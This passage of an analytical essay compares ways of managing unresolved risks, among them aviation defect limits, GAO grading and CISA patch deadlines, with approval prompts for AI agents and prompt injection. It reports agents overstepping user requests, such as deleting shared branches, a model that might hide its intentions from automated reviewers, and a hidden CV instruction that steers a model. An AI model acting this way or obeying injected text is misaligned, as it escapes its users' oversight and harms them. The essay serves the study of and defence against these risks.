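The NTSB (2023) retired the Most Wanted List at the end of 2023. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the list had served the agency well, "especially in the days before social media," but that the Board could respond more nimbly without a formal list. In the announcement, the NTSB credited the list with the completion of PTC and gave no evidence that the list had stopped working.

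The Board had already tried to make the list easier to notice by cutting it from 21 issues to ten in 2011. The NTSB's *Most Wanted List Archive* gives a total of 422 improvements since 1990, but the total seems to include the same issue once for each year it was listed, because the separate lists add up to about that number.

With only ten places on the list, the Board had to leave out some unsolved problems. PTC was on the lists for 2013, 2014 and 2015. The 2016 list had a broader entry about completing "rail safety initiatives," and the 2017–2018 list had no separate entry for PTC. The fatal accidents in Washington State and South Carolina happened during those two years, and PTC returned to the list in 2019.

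The NTSB still makes recommendations and publishes their status. In 2023 it had more than 240 open recommendations from its rail, transit and hazardous-materials investigations. But without a list, people are less likely to notice when the NTSB stops pressing an old problem. When it dropped PTC from the list in 2008, a senator issued a statement the same day.

### How the High-Risk List grades progress

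The High-Risk List began with 14 areas. Most concern money and management, but some concern safety, including food inspection and toxic chemicals. Before adding an area, GAO considers whether it affects matters such as public health or national security, and whether at least $1 billion is at risk. An area must make progress on five criteria before GAO will remove it. GAO's *High Risk List* defines them roughly as follows.

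| Criterion | What GAO looks for |
|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | Strong commitment and support from the top |
| Capacity | Enough people and resources to resolve the risk |
| Action plan | A plan that identifies the root cause and the solutions, and provides for substantially completing the corrective work |
| Monitoring | A program to check independently that the measures work and will last |
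| Demonstrated progress | Evidence that the agency is carrying out the measures and resolving the problem |

GAO grades a criterion "met" if no significant action remains, "partially met" if the agency has taken some but not all of the necessary actions, and "not met" if it has taken few or none. Since 2015 it has shown the grades on a five-pointed star.

This gives an unsolved problem a status between fixed and ignored, which the Most Wanted List did not. In October 2008 PTC would probably have earned a good grade for leadership commitment, because of the new law, but a poor one for demonstrated progress, so a list that used GAO's criteria would have kept it.

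The middle grade, "partially met," is very broad, however. GAO's *Heightened Attention Could Save Billions More and Improve Government Efficiency and Effectiveness* (2025), the latest edition, grades 36 areas on five criteria each. Of those 180 grades, 43 are "met," 125 are "partially met" and 12 are "not met." An agency that has just started work can get the same grade as one that has nearly finished, so an area may improve for years without any change in its grades.

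Security clearances returned to the High-Risk List after GAO had removed them. GAO listed the Defense Department's system for vetting people who handle secrets in 2005 and removed it in 2011. GAO's *High-Risk Series* notes that the agency added the government-wide clearance process in 2018, without waiting for the next regular update. The IBM Center for The Business of Government counts it among the two new areas in the 2019 edition. By 2025 the process had improved since the previous edition, meeting two criteria and partially meeting three, but GAO still thought the government could manage it better. The second listing was wider than the first, so this was not strictly a relapse, but the 2011 removal did not mean that the government had solved the problem for good.

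Meeting all five criteria does not guarantee removal. The National Flood Insurance Program, listed since 2006, met all of them in 2025 but stayed on the list. GAO notes that it will probably need new legislation.

The 2025 edition lists 38 areas, including a new one for disaster assistance. Ten areas had improved since 2023, three had worsened and 20 had not changed. GAO had no earlier grades to compare for the other five. The previous edition, GAO's *Efforts Made to Achieve Progress Need to Be Maintained and Expanded* (2023), reported improvement in 16 of 34 areas, the most since grading began. The next edition is due in 2027.

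GAO has removed 29 areas from the High-Risk List since 1990, after a median of six years. The areas still listed in 2025 had been there for a median of 17 years, and five of them dated from the first list. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because areas resolved quickly come off the list and difficult ones accumulate. Some removals also had little to do with repair. Three of the 29 areas were censuses and one was the Year 2000 computer problem, all of which had an end date.

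### Whether listing changes what agencies do

GAO credits efforts to address high-risk areas with $759 billion in financial benefits between 2006 and 2024. This total does not show how much the list itself achieved, since agencies might have made some of the savings anyway and GAO does not compare listed problems with unlisted ones.

A secretary of defense sent a memorandum to the whole department calling for steps to get its business computer systems off the High-Risk List, so the listing mattered to someone with power. In 2021, GAO removed the department's management of its bases and buildings from the list after 24 years. Federal News Network reports that Gene Dodaro, who then headed GAO, attributed this partly to Congress, which had held regular hearings and written requirements into law. Dodaro added that in some cases funds had been withheld until the department produced proper plans.

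Food safety has gone less well. GAO added federal oversight of food safety to the list in 2007. In 2009 the government set up a working group to coordinate the agencies involved, but the group has not met since 2011. In 2025 the area partially met three of the five criteria and did not meet the other two. These cases suggest that listing a problem works best when someone who controls an agency's budget or staff takes up the problem, but there are too few cases to prove it.

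Government Executive's *The Secret to Staying Off the High-Risk List* (2016) describes a study of the list's first 25 years by Donald Kettl, a scholar of public administration. Kettl found that the actions that got programs off the list differed from the root causes that had put them on it. Updating old computer systems was among the most common of these actions. Like the accident studies, an account of successful programs cannot show that these actions caused the success.

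### The objection that a permanent list becomes background

People may stop noticing a list that has contained many of the same problems for decades. In March 2025, Dodaro told lawmakers that members of the Trump administration's new team looking for savings across the government had asked some questions about GAO's report but had not met with GAO, according to Federal News Network's *‘How you do it matters’* (2025). One might have expected the team to start with GAO's list, so this is some evidence of inattention, but it is weak because the team had been at work for only a couple of months and may have had political reasons for ignoring GAO.

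The removals give some reason to doubt the objection. Three of the five areas GAO removed between 2019 and 2023 had been on the list for at least 20 years, including the Defense Department's supply chain, at 29 years. Agencies and Congress were evidently still willing to work on them after ten or more editions of the list.

Grades may help here, as they might in the public scoring of AI models. Regular readers learn nothing new from an entry that only repeats that food safety is high-risk, just as a nurse learns nothing from an alarm for a heart rhythm she already knows about. If a grade falls, readers learn that something has changed. In the 2025 edition, GAO lowered the grades for managing federal property, where overdue maintenance had grown from $170 billion in 2017 to $370 billion in 2024. But most grades don't change between editions, so readers who look only for changes would miss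 food safety, where two of the five criteria are still not met.

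## Time limits on flying with known defects

GAO can grade a problem "partially met" for decades without the agency ever reaching a date when it has to stop what it is doing. Airlines, by contrast, may fly with some broken equipment only under written conditions and for a set number of days. If nobody has repaired the equipment by then, the aircraft stays on the ground. This is a time-limited exception, meaning permission to operate with a known defect until a set date.

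### What an airline may leave broken

An airliner is certified on the assumption that everything required for safe flight is working. Applied literally, this would ground an aircraft for a failed landing light even in daytime. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, decided that some flights could be safe with certain equipment not working, and created the minimum equipment list. FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains how the list works.

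For each type of aircraft, the manufacturer proposes a master list of equipment that may be out of order at takeoff, and a board of specialists and FAA inspectors decides what goes on it. Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter than the master list but not looser, and an FAA inspector approves it. Wings, engines and landing gear are not listed, and anything unlisted that affects airworthiness must work before takeoff. An airline that wants to add an item must explain, among other things, which further failure would be most serious, how much work the defect would add for the crew, and how the aircraft would perform in an emergency.

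Each item's repair category sets its time limit. If the limit is in days, the day the fault is recorded does not count.

| Category | Time allowed for repair | Extension the airline can give itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item, in days, flights or hours | None |
| B | 3 calendar days | One, of up to 3 days |
| C | 10 calendar days | One, of up to 10 days |
| D | 120 calendar days | None |

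Many items also come with compensating procedures. Mechanics may have to switch off or secure the faulty part before the aircraft flies, and the crew may have to avoid ice, darkness or high altitude. These conditions have to be specific, so the FAA may not approve an entry that merely allows equipment to be broken "provided procedures do not require its use."

### One defect from discovery to repair

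Suppose a crew reports at 10 a.m. on January 26 that the distance measuring equipment has stopped working. This equipment shows how far the aircraft is from a radio beacon. The airline's list puts it in category C and allows flights without it below 24,000 feet. Before the next takeoff, a mechanic records the fault, switches the unit off and labels it. The dispatcher notes the defect on the flight's release document, plans a lower route and adds fuel, because jets burn more at low altitude. If the crew had noticed the fault while taxiing, they would have had to wait for the same steps before taking off.

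The ten days start on January 27 and end at midnight on February 5. Meanwhile, a supervisor has to review why the repair is late and when it will happen. If the replacement part has not arrived, the airline can extend the deadline by up to ten days, to February 15, and should tell the FAA within 24 hours. Only the FAA can allow more time after that, and it rarely does. Without its permission, the aircraft is no longer airworthy on February 16 and cannot fly passengers until a mechanic fixes the equipment.

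During those three weeks, the people who dispatch and fly the aircraft see the unrepaired defect in their paperwork, and it changes the route they fly. The extra fuel also gives the airline a reason to finish the repair early. Most importantly, the permission expires even if everybody forgets about the defect, whereas NASA's waivers for the booster seals could continue for as long as managers kept signing them. The airline and the FAA agree on the limit before anything breaks, so they don't have to set it while a full aircraft waits at the gate.

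The rule works less well when defects accumulate. Each may be harmless by itself, but a fault in one system can make a fault in another more serious. The FAA tells airlines to consider such combinations and to track the number of deferred repairs on each aircraft, but it leaves much of this to staff judgment. Its guidance gives no figures on how often airlines extend or miss a limit, so the case for the system is based more on its design than on measured results.

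### Tolerable risk in British safety law

Unlike a broken instrument, many industrial hazards cannot be scheduled for repair. A chemical plant that stores chlorine will be dangerous for as long as it does so. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), deals with such hazards by asking whether the risk is tolerable.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites where a major chemical accident could happen, divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, and risks in the bottom region are low enough to be broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* sets the upper boundary at an annual risk of death of roughly 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, and the lower boundary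 at roughly 1 in a million.

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* describes the test of whether a further precaution is reasonably practicable as weighing the risk against the trouble of reducing it. The test favors safety, because under *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

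Suppose a machine exposes ten workers to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, and a guard would halve that risk for 20 years. The guard would prevent 0.01 deaths on average. If the firm values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £20,000. A guard that costs £30,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but the British test would probably require the firm to fit it. The firm would not have to fit one that costs £1 million. No fixed ratio defines a grossly disproportionate cost, so cases between these two can be hard to decide. Automatic braking on US railroads, which the FRA expected to cost about 20 times its safety benefits, might have failed even this test.

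People tolerate a risk when they put up with it for some benefit, on the understanding that somebody is controlling it and looking for ways to reduce it. People who find a risk acceptable are content to leave it as it is. A town may tolerate a chlorine store because it needs clean water, even if nobody who lives next to the store would call the risk acceptable. NASA treated foam loss as a closed issue once it was labeled an "accepted risk", but a tolerable risk is supposed to stay under review.

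Bampton (2025), in slides for a conference on workplace ventilation, says employers must keep reviewing both the risk and the possible ways to reduce it after the first assessment, as circumstances and technology change. A precaution that was too expensive five years ago may be cheap now. Bampton adds that an employer who follows up-to-date good practice usually does not need to weigh the costs and risks again, because the people who established the practice have already done so. This helps less with a new technology, for which good practice may not exist yet.

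This doctrine suits a chronic finding better than the airline rule does, because it does not depend on a repair existing. Its weakness is that a general duty to review has no deadline. A company can write "no further measures practicable" every year, and it may take an inspector or an accident to show that nobody had looked for any.

### Alarms that return and patches that fall due

Industrial control rooms use short, time-limited exceptions for alarms. An alarm may stay on for days because a pump is out of service or its limit does not suit how the plant is running. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) lists alarms that stay on for more than 24 hours as a common problem. Operators can temporarily hide, or "shelve", such an alarm. According to exida's *Alarm Shelving Relieve the Symptoms of Nuisance Alarms*, two industry standards now require control systems to offer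 this function.

In a system described in Rockwell Automation's *Unshelve an alarm condition*, a shelved alarm returns automatically when the set period expires, which reminds an operator who has forgotten it. Rubicon Water's *Shelving and Unshelving Alarms in the Alarm List* describes a system in which operators can extend the period, but the maximum still runs from the moment they first shelved the alarm, so repeated short extensions cannot hide it forever. They may be able to shelve it again once it has returned.

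The US government sets deadlines for repairing software. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In June 2026, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws faster and allowed them to defer less dangerous ones (CISA, 2026). Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to adopt the new deadlines.

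The deadline depends on whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether outsiders can reach the affected system over a public network, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives them total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations. For a flaw in the catalog, an agency has three days if two or more of the other conditions are met, and 14 days otherwise. If a three-day case involves total control, the agency must also check whether somebody has already broken in. Flaws outside the catalog have limits ranging from three days to the next scheduled upgrade.

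An agency can get more time to fix a flaw by reducing the danger. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that taking a system off the internet can change its deadline. For example, a cataloged flaw that attackers can exploit automatically for partial control must be fixed within three days on a public system but within 14 days on an internal one. Airlines similarly get longer to repair equipment that matters less, but here the organization can move the defect into a slower category itself.

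The short limits are already in use. In late October 2026, CISA gave federal agencies only until that Thursday to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*.

Compliance has been poor, though most of the figures are for organizations that the federal deadlines do not bind. *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), by the security company Bitsight, found that organizations fixed only 40 percent of cataloged flaws by CISA's deadline. The median time to fix a detected flaw was 175 days if it was in the catalog and 621 days if it was not. Agencies under CISA's orders were 63 percent more likely to meet the deadlines, which suggests that a binding deadline helps, but agencies also differ from private companies in other ways. CyberScoop reports more recent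 figures from a Verizon study of over 13,000 organizations. They fully fixed 26 percent of cataloged flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and the median time for a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days. The number of flaws they had to fix had also grown.

Federal agencies also miss deadlines. In *DOI's Information Systems at Increased Risk Due to Unmitigated Vulnerabilities*, the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General counted 9,384 cataloged vulnerabilities on the department's systems that were past their deadline. That total presumably includes the same flaw on many machines.

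The consequences of missing a deadline probably explain part of the difference from aviation. An airliner with an expired exception loses its permission to fly, but a server with an overdue patch keeps running. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that CISA's earlier order made agencies report their progress but did not penalize those that were late. Switching off an overdue server would be a stronger sanction, but it could stop a service that people depend on, much as enforcing the 2015 train-control deadline would have stopped chlorine deliveries.

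### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire in midair over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto an exposed hot pipe and ignited. All 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer, to investigate. In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he called the fire "an accident waiting to happen" and traced its deeper causes to organization and management.

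The Nimrod had a safety case, a document meant to show that an operator has identified and controlled a system's hazards. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and about 30 percent unclassified, but the work was signed off as complete. One of the open hazards was the fire hazard from the hot pipe, which the ministry's team later rated "tolerable" without a proper assessment. Many of the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been flying for over 30 years.

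The Nimrod's open hazards were neither fixed nor ignored, but nobody was obliged to act on them. An open hazard did not restrict where or how the aircraft flew, or set a date by which it had to stop flying. An airliner with a broken landing light would have faced a firmer limit. The rating "tolerable" made matters worse, because the team used it to settle the question, when under the British doctrine it should have committed them to further work.

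The approvals also gave little protection. According to *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, the officer who signed off the safety case had failed to check it carefully. The article compares the safety case with the hygiene plan of a butcher whose meat caused an outbreak of food poisoning. Inspectors did not notice that the plan contained false statements and left out the process that caused the outbreak. In both cases, people seem to have checked that a document existed more carefully than they checked its contents.

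Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Haddon-Cave on "a yawning gap between the appearance and reality of safety." His Review made 90 recommendations. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* describes one proposal, which was to replace safety cases with shorter, easily understood "risk cases" that organizations write themselves. The new name would at least remind readers that risks remain, but shortening a document doesn't make it more accurate. The Nimrod, like the Shuttle, is also an example chosen because of its outcome.

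### Routine renewal and flaws without a repair

A time limit can also fail because people keep renewing it. The FAA makes this difficult by letting an airline extend a limit only once, for no longer than the original period, and it can withdraw the privilege from an airline that abuses it. An airline could still record a repair that does not last, log the same fault the next morning and start a new ten-day period. Somebody would have to compare the dates in its records to notice the pattern.

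Elsewhere, the person who grants a renewal often works for the organization that wants it. Tracking how often that person refuses, or demands a new precaution first, is a useful check. If nobody has refused in three years, renewal has probably become a formality, though every request may have been sound.

The analogy with aircraft is weakest where no repair exists. An airline can order a new instrument, and CISA's three-day limit assumes that a patch or another remedy is available. The law firm Wiley Rein points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that the agency's guidance does not cover flaws for which there is no patch. Many AI flaws have no patch either. A developer that gave itself ten days to stop a model from ever obeying hidden instructions would miss the deadline. It would then have to withdraw the product or keep extending the deadline,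 and its staff would soon stop taking the deadline seriously.

A company can instead put the time limit on a particular use of the model. It might, for example, let an AI agent read incoming email and make small payments for 90 days. On day 91 the agent would lose access to the payment system unless somebody outside the product team had repeated the security tests and confirmed that the spending cap still worked. Under the British cost test, the reviewer would also ask whether any new protection had become affordable since the last review. The FAA's cap on extensions would not carry over, because the flaw might outlast any number of 90-day periods. Renewal would be routine by design, so the company would depend on reviewers who were still willing to refuse after approving many renewals.

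## Approval prompts for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that works through software tools, so it can edit files, run commands or send messages by itself. The software pauses before some of these actions and asks the user to allow or deny them. Like the reviewer of a 90-day permission, the user has to stay willing to refuse, sometimes dozens of times a day.

Developers include approval prompts because they cannot guarantee that an agent will do only what its user wants. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes four ways Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can go wrong. It can be overeager and go further than the user meant. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program's code), and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. An agent can also make a mistake, such as treating a shared resource as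 a test copy, or fall for a prompt injection. A model could also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic says it does not currently see this in practice. An approval prompt gives the user a chance to stop any of these, but only if the user reads it.

### How often people approve, and how long they look

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Anthropic had earlier put the figure at 93 percent. The rate alone does not show that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most are for routine commands. If one in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.5 percent.

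Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out what people miss in approval prompts. Partway through each session, the organizers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in a session, but about 5 percent did after 50 or more prompts.

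The decline fits habituation, but five in six testers approved the command even early on, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Some testers may have already formed the habit in earlier work. People protecting their own code might also do better than testers in a test environment. Anthropic was comparing manual approval with a product it wanted customers to adopt.

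Many users avoid the prompts altogether. In June 2026 about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. OpenAI has seen similar behavior with its programming agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside the company allowed every command that starts with "python".

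Users give AI agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but more interruptions do not necessarily mean that users are watching more for danger, since they most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections, or because the agent was slow or doing too much.

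*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully. About a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

People also review the finished code that agents submit to shared projects. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 regular reviewers through 11,429 reviews over seven months. The reviewers approved 30.1 percent of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 percent in the second. They wrote 22 percent fewer comments on the code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, partly because approval of human-written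 code in the same projects fell over the period. But they could not measure the quality of the agents' code, and developers updated the agents during those months. Better code would also get more approvals and need fewer comments.

The best figures on how long people look at a prompt come from experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Those who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on the prompts in total, or about eight seconds on each.

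### Experiments on repeated security warnings

Computer-security researchers studied this problem before agents were common. Anderson, Vance and colleagues showed people security warnings in a brain scanner and saw activity in the visual processing areas fall sharply with repetition. They concluded that habituation comes from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness. Another study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found a large drop after only the second exposure.

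Earlier experiments had covered single sessions. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) reports an experiment in which Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eyes on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed between showings, for example by turning red or jiggling. On average, a participant's eyes settled on 9.1 places in an image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline, and the scans showed no significant recovery on the last day. Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly.

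People can glance at a warning and still obey it, so the researchers also ran a field experiment with 102 students over 15 weekdays. Each day the students installed and ranked three phone apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told the students to reject any app whose list included one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. On average, the students saw fewer than five lists a day.

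At the start, students rejected 87 percent of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same design rejected 55 percent, and those who saw a changing design rejected 76 percent. Changing the appearance therefore prevented about two-thirds of the decline. After a break of a day or more, the odds that a student would reject a risky app roughly doubled, though this was barely significant on a one-sided test.

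Habituation explains these results better than the other reasons a response can fade. In a survey afterwards, the students still rated the four risky permissions as very worrying, so they had not come to see them as normal. The changing design also helped, which it should not have if the students had decided that the warnings were false. However, some students may have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app.

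According to *The Fog of Warnings*, people who get used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings, unless the warnings look different or require a different kind of response. If an agent uses the same box to ask about listing a folder and deleting it, the deletion request is therefore probably easier to miss. In an earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues cite, only 14 percent of users immediately noticed that the content of a familiar message had changed. A similar share of Anthropic's testers caught the planted command, although the tasks were different.

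### Showing the consequence of an action

A new design helps only if the user can judge what the prompt describes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Most of those users had let actions run automatically. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a short command that starts a script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

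Even a readable prompt can omit information the user needs to judge a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies full invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks harmless, so the last step gives no reason to object. Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

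| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

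Most of the improvement came from extra information. Organizing the same facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but with so few volunteers the difference could be due to chance. The fullest prompts also took at least twice as long to judge as the shortest. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes, so this design is practical only for an agent that rarely asks for approval.

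### Asking less often

An agent can ask for approval only before actions that would be hard to undo or could do serious damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* sets out a similar policy. This could greatly reduce the number of prompts, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. But the software may misclassify a dangerous action as low-risk, in which case nobody sees a prompt.

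It is also uncertain whether people check more carefully when they see fewer prompts. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's experiment went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 60 percent of these. In another group, software approved eight harmless actions automatically, so participants saw only ten prompts, including all seven for the unrequested actions. They blocked 54 percent of the unrequested actions.

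A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. These participants saw about 11 prompts each and blocked only 40 percent of the unrequested actions. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask", and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about.

The simulated day took only minutes, so participants had little fatigue that a shorter list of prompts could relieve. Some of the unrequested actions may also have seemed helpful, such as a call to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. And Yan assigned all the later recruits to the group that set rules, so assignment was not fully random. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will examine ten prompts more closely than 18. In a simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which assumed that each prompt makes the next approval more likely, asking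 less often helped only if the remaining prompts were the important ones.

Another option is to show the user the agent's whole plan before it starts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users probably reject many of those plans out of preference rather than because of danger, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says users can still step in while the agent carries out the plan. They may need to, because a plan cannot cover everything the agent will come across.

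### Restricted environments and automated review

A sandbox is a restricted environment where an agent can work freely but needs permission to reach anything outside. Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Unlike an approval prompt, a sandbox keeps limiting harm when nobody is paying attention.

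However, somebody has to set up the sandbox correctly, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. An agent can also damage whatever is inside the sandbox. Some of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they paid less attention when an agent worked in a controlled environment.

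The other 720 actions in OpenAI's snapshot would each have interrupted a user. Instead, a separate model checked them against the user's request and the security policy. It approved 713 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections, the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three actions reached a person. Anthropic made a similar system the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026.

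Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on the same planted commands as the 1,053 testers. The reviewer blocked 89 percent of them and did equally well late in long sessions. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and let through only six that testers had stopped. It was less reliable in an earlier test on 52 real actions that exceeded the agent's instructions. According to Anthropic, it missed 17 percent of those, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. It also blocked 0.4 percent of routine actions by mistake.

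Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automated review. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the planted commands, because people who choose manual approval may do different work and because a model graded the harm.

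Automated review brings new risks. If the reviewer wrongly allows an action, the user may never look at it, and a blind spot in a widely used model affects everyone who relies on it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their system does not guarantee security and should not be relied on to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic concedes that people who carefully read every prompt may lose some protection by switching to automated review. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses automated review for all coding work but goes back to approving each action when the work affects other teams.

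### Checking approvals afterwards

Companies can also inspect a sample of approved actions later. Yu and colleagues suggest rechecking long runs of approvals, rotating reviewers, and showing reviewers charts of how their own approval rates have changed. These checks don't interrupt the work, and they can reveal that a reviewer has stopped examining actions before approving them.

Random checks of approved actions come too late to stop an email that the agent has already sent, and a small sample will usually miss rare harm. If one approved action in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 100 has less than a 10 percent chance of including one. Long runs of approvals are also weak evidence of careless reviewing when most requests are safe. Someone who approves 97 percent of requests has about a one-in-five chance of approving any given 50 in a row, even if every decision is sound.

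A company would learn more by showing its staff a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many people refuse it. It would have to do this sparingly, because staff who saw many imitations might start to assume that a real dangerous request was another test.

### Whether the approval step only shifts blame

*The human in the loop illusion*, in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites the 93 percent approval rate as evidence that human approval is not working as a meaningful safety control. If so, the main effect of a prompt may be to make the user look responsible for what the agent does next. In Yan's study, users who set their own rules approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. An investigator reading the log would conclude that they had knowingly agreed to nearly all of them. Blaming those users would be unfair if the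 prompt was unclear or if repetition had dulled their attention, as Anderson and colleagues found with security warnings.

Defenders of approval steps can reply that a rare, well-chosen prompt still works. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 percent said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the volunteers who saw the best prompt refused three-quarters of the unsafe requests. But half of all the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session, and most approved it.

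None of these experiments tested prompts that were rare, usually important and spread over months of ordinary work. Responses at the Harlem hospital did not get faster after it cut its alarms, so developers should not assume that attention will return as soon as unnecessary prompts are removed. A developer that counts user approval as a safeguard should measure what share of planted dangerous requests its users refuse. If users refuse only one in seven, as in Anthropic's test, the developer needs to rely mainly on limits that do not depend on users' attention.

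## Prompt injection, a flaw that may never be fully fixed

Developers ask users to approve an agent's actions partly because of prompt injection, the risk that the agent obeys instructions hidden in something it reads. Prompt injection fits the definition of a chronic finding better than automatic braking or hospital alarms do. People have known about it since 2022 and developers measure it repeatedly, but nobody has a complete fix at any price.

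### Why a model mixes up instructions and data

Suppose a recruiter uses a language model to score job applications. The software gives the model an instruction to judge whether a CV meets the requirements, followed by the CV's text. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV asking for an interview. The recruiter can't see it, but the model processes it with everything else and may approve the candidate. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* uses this example to explain the flaw. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote the post, which the NCSC published on December 8, 2025.

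Databases have a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a field on a web page, and the database behind the page runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately to the database, which then never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. The software joins the developer's instructions and the CV into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from all the earlier ones.

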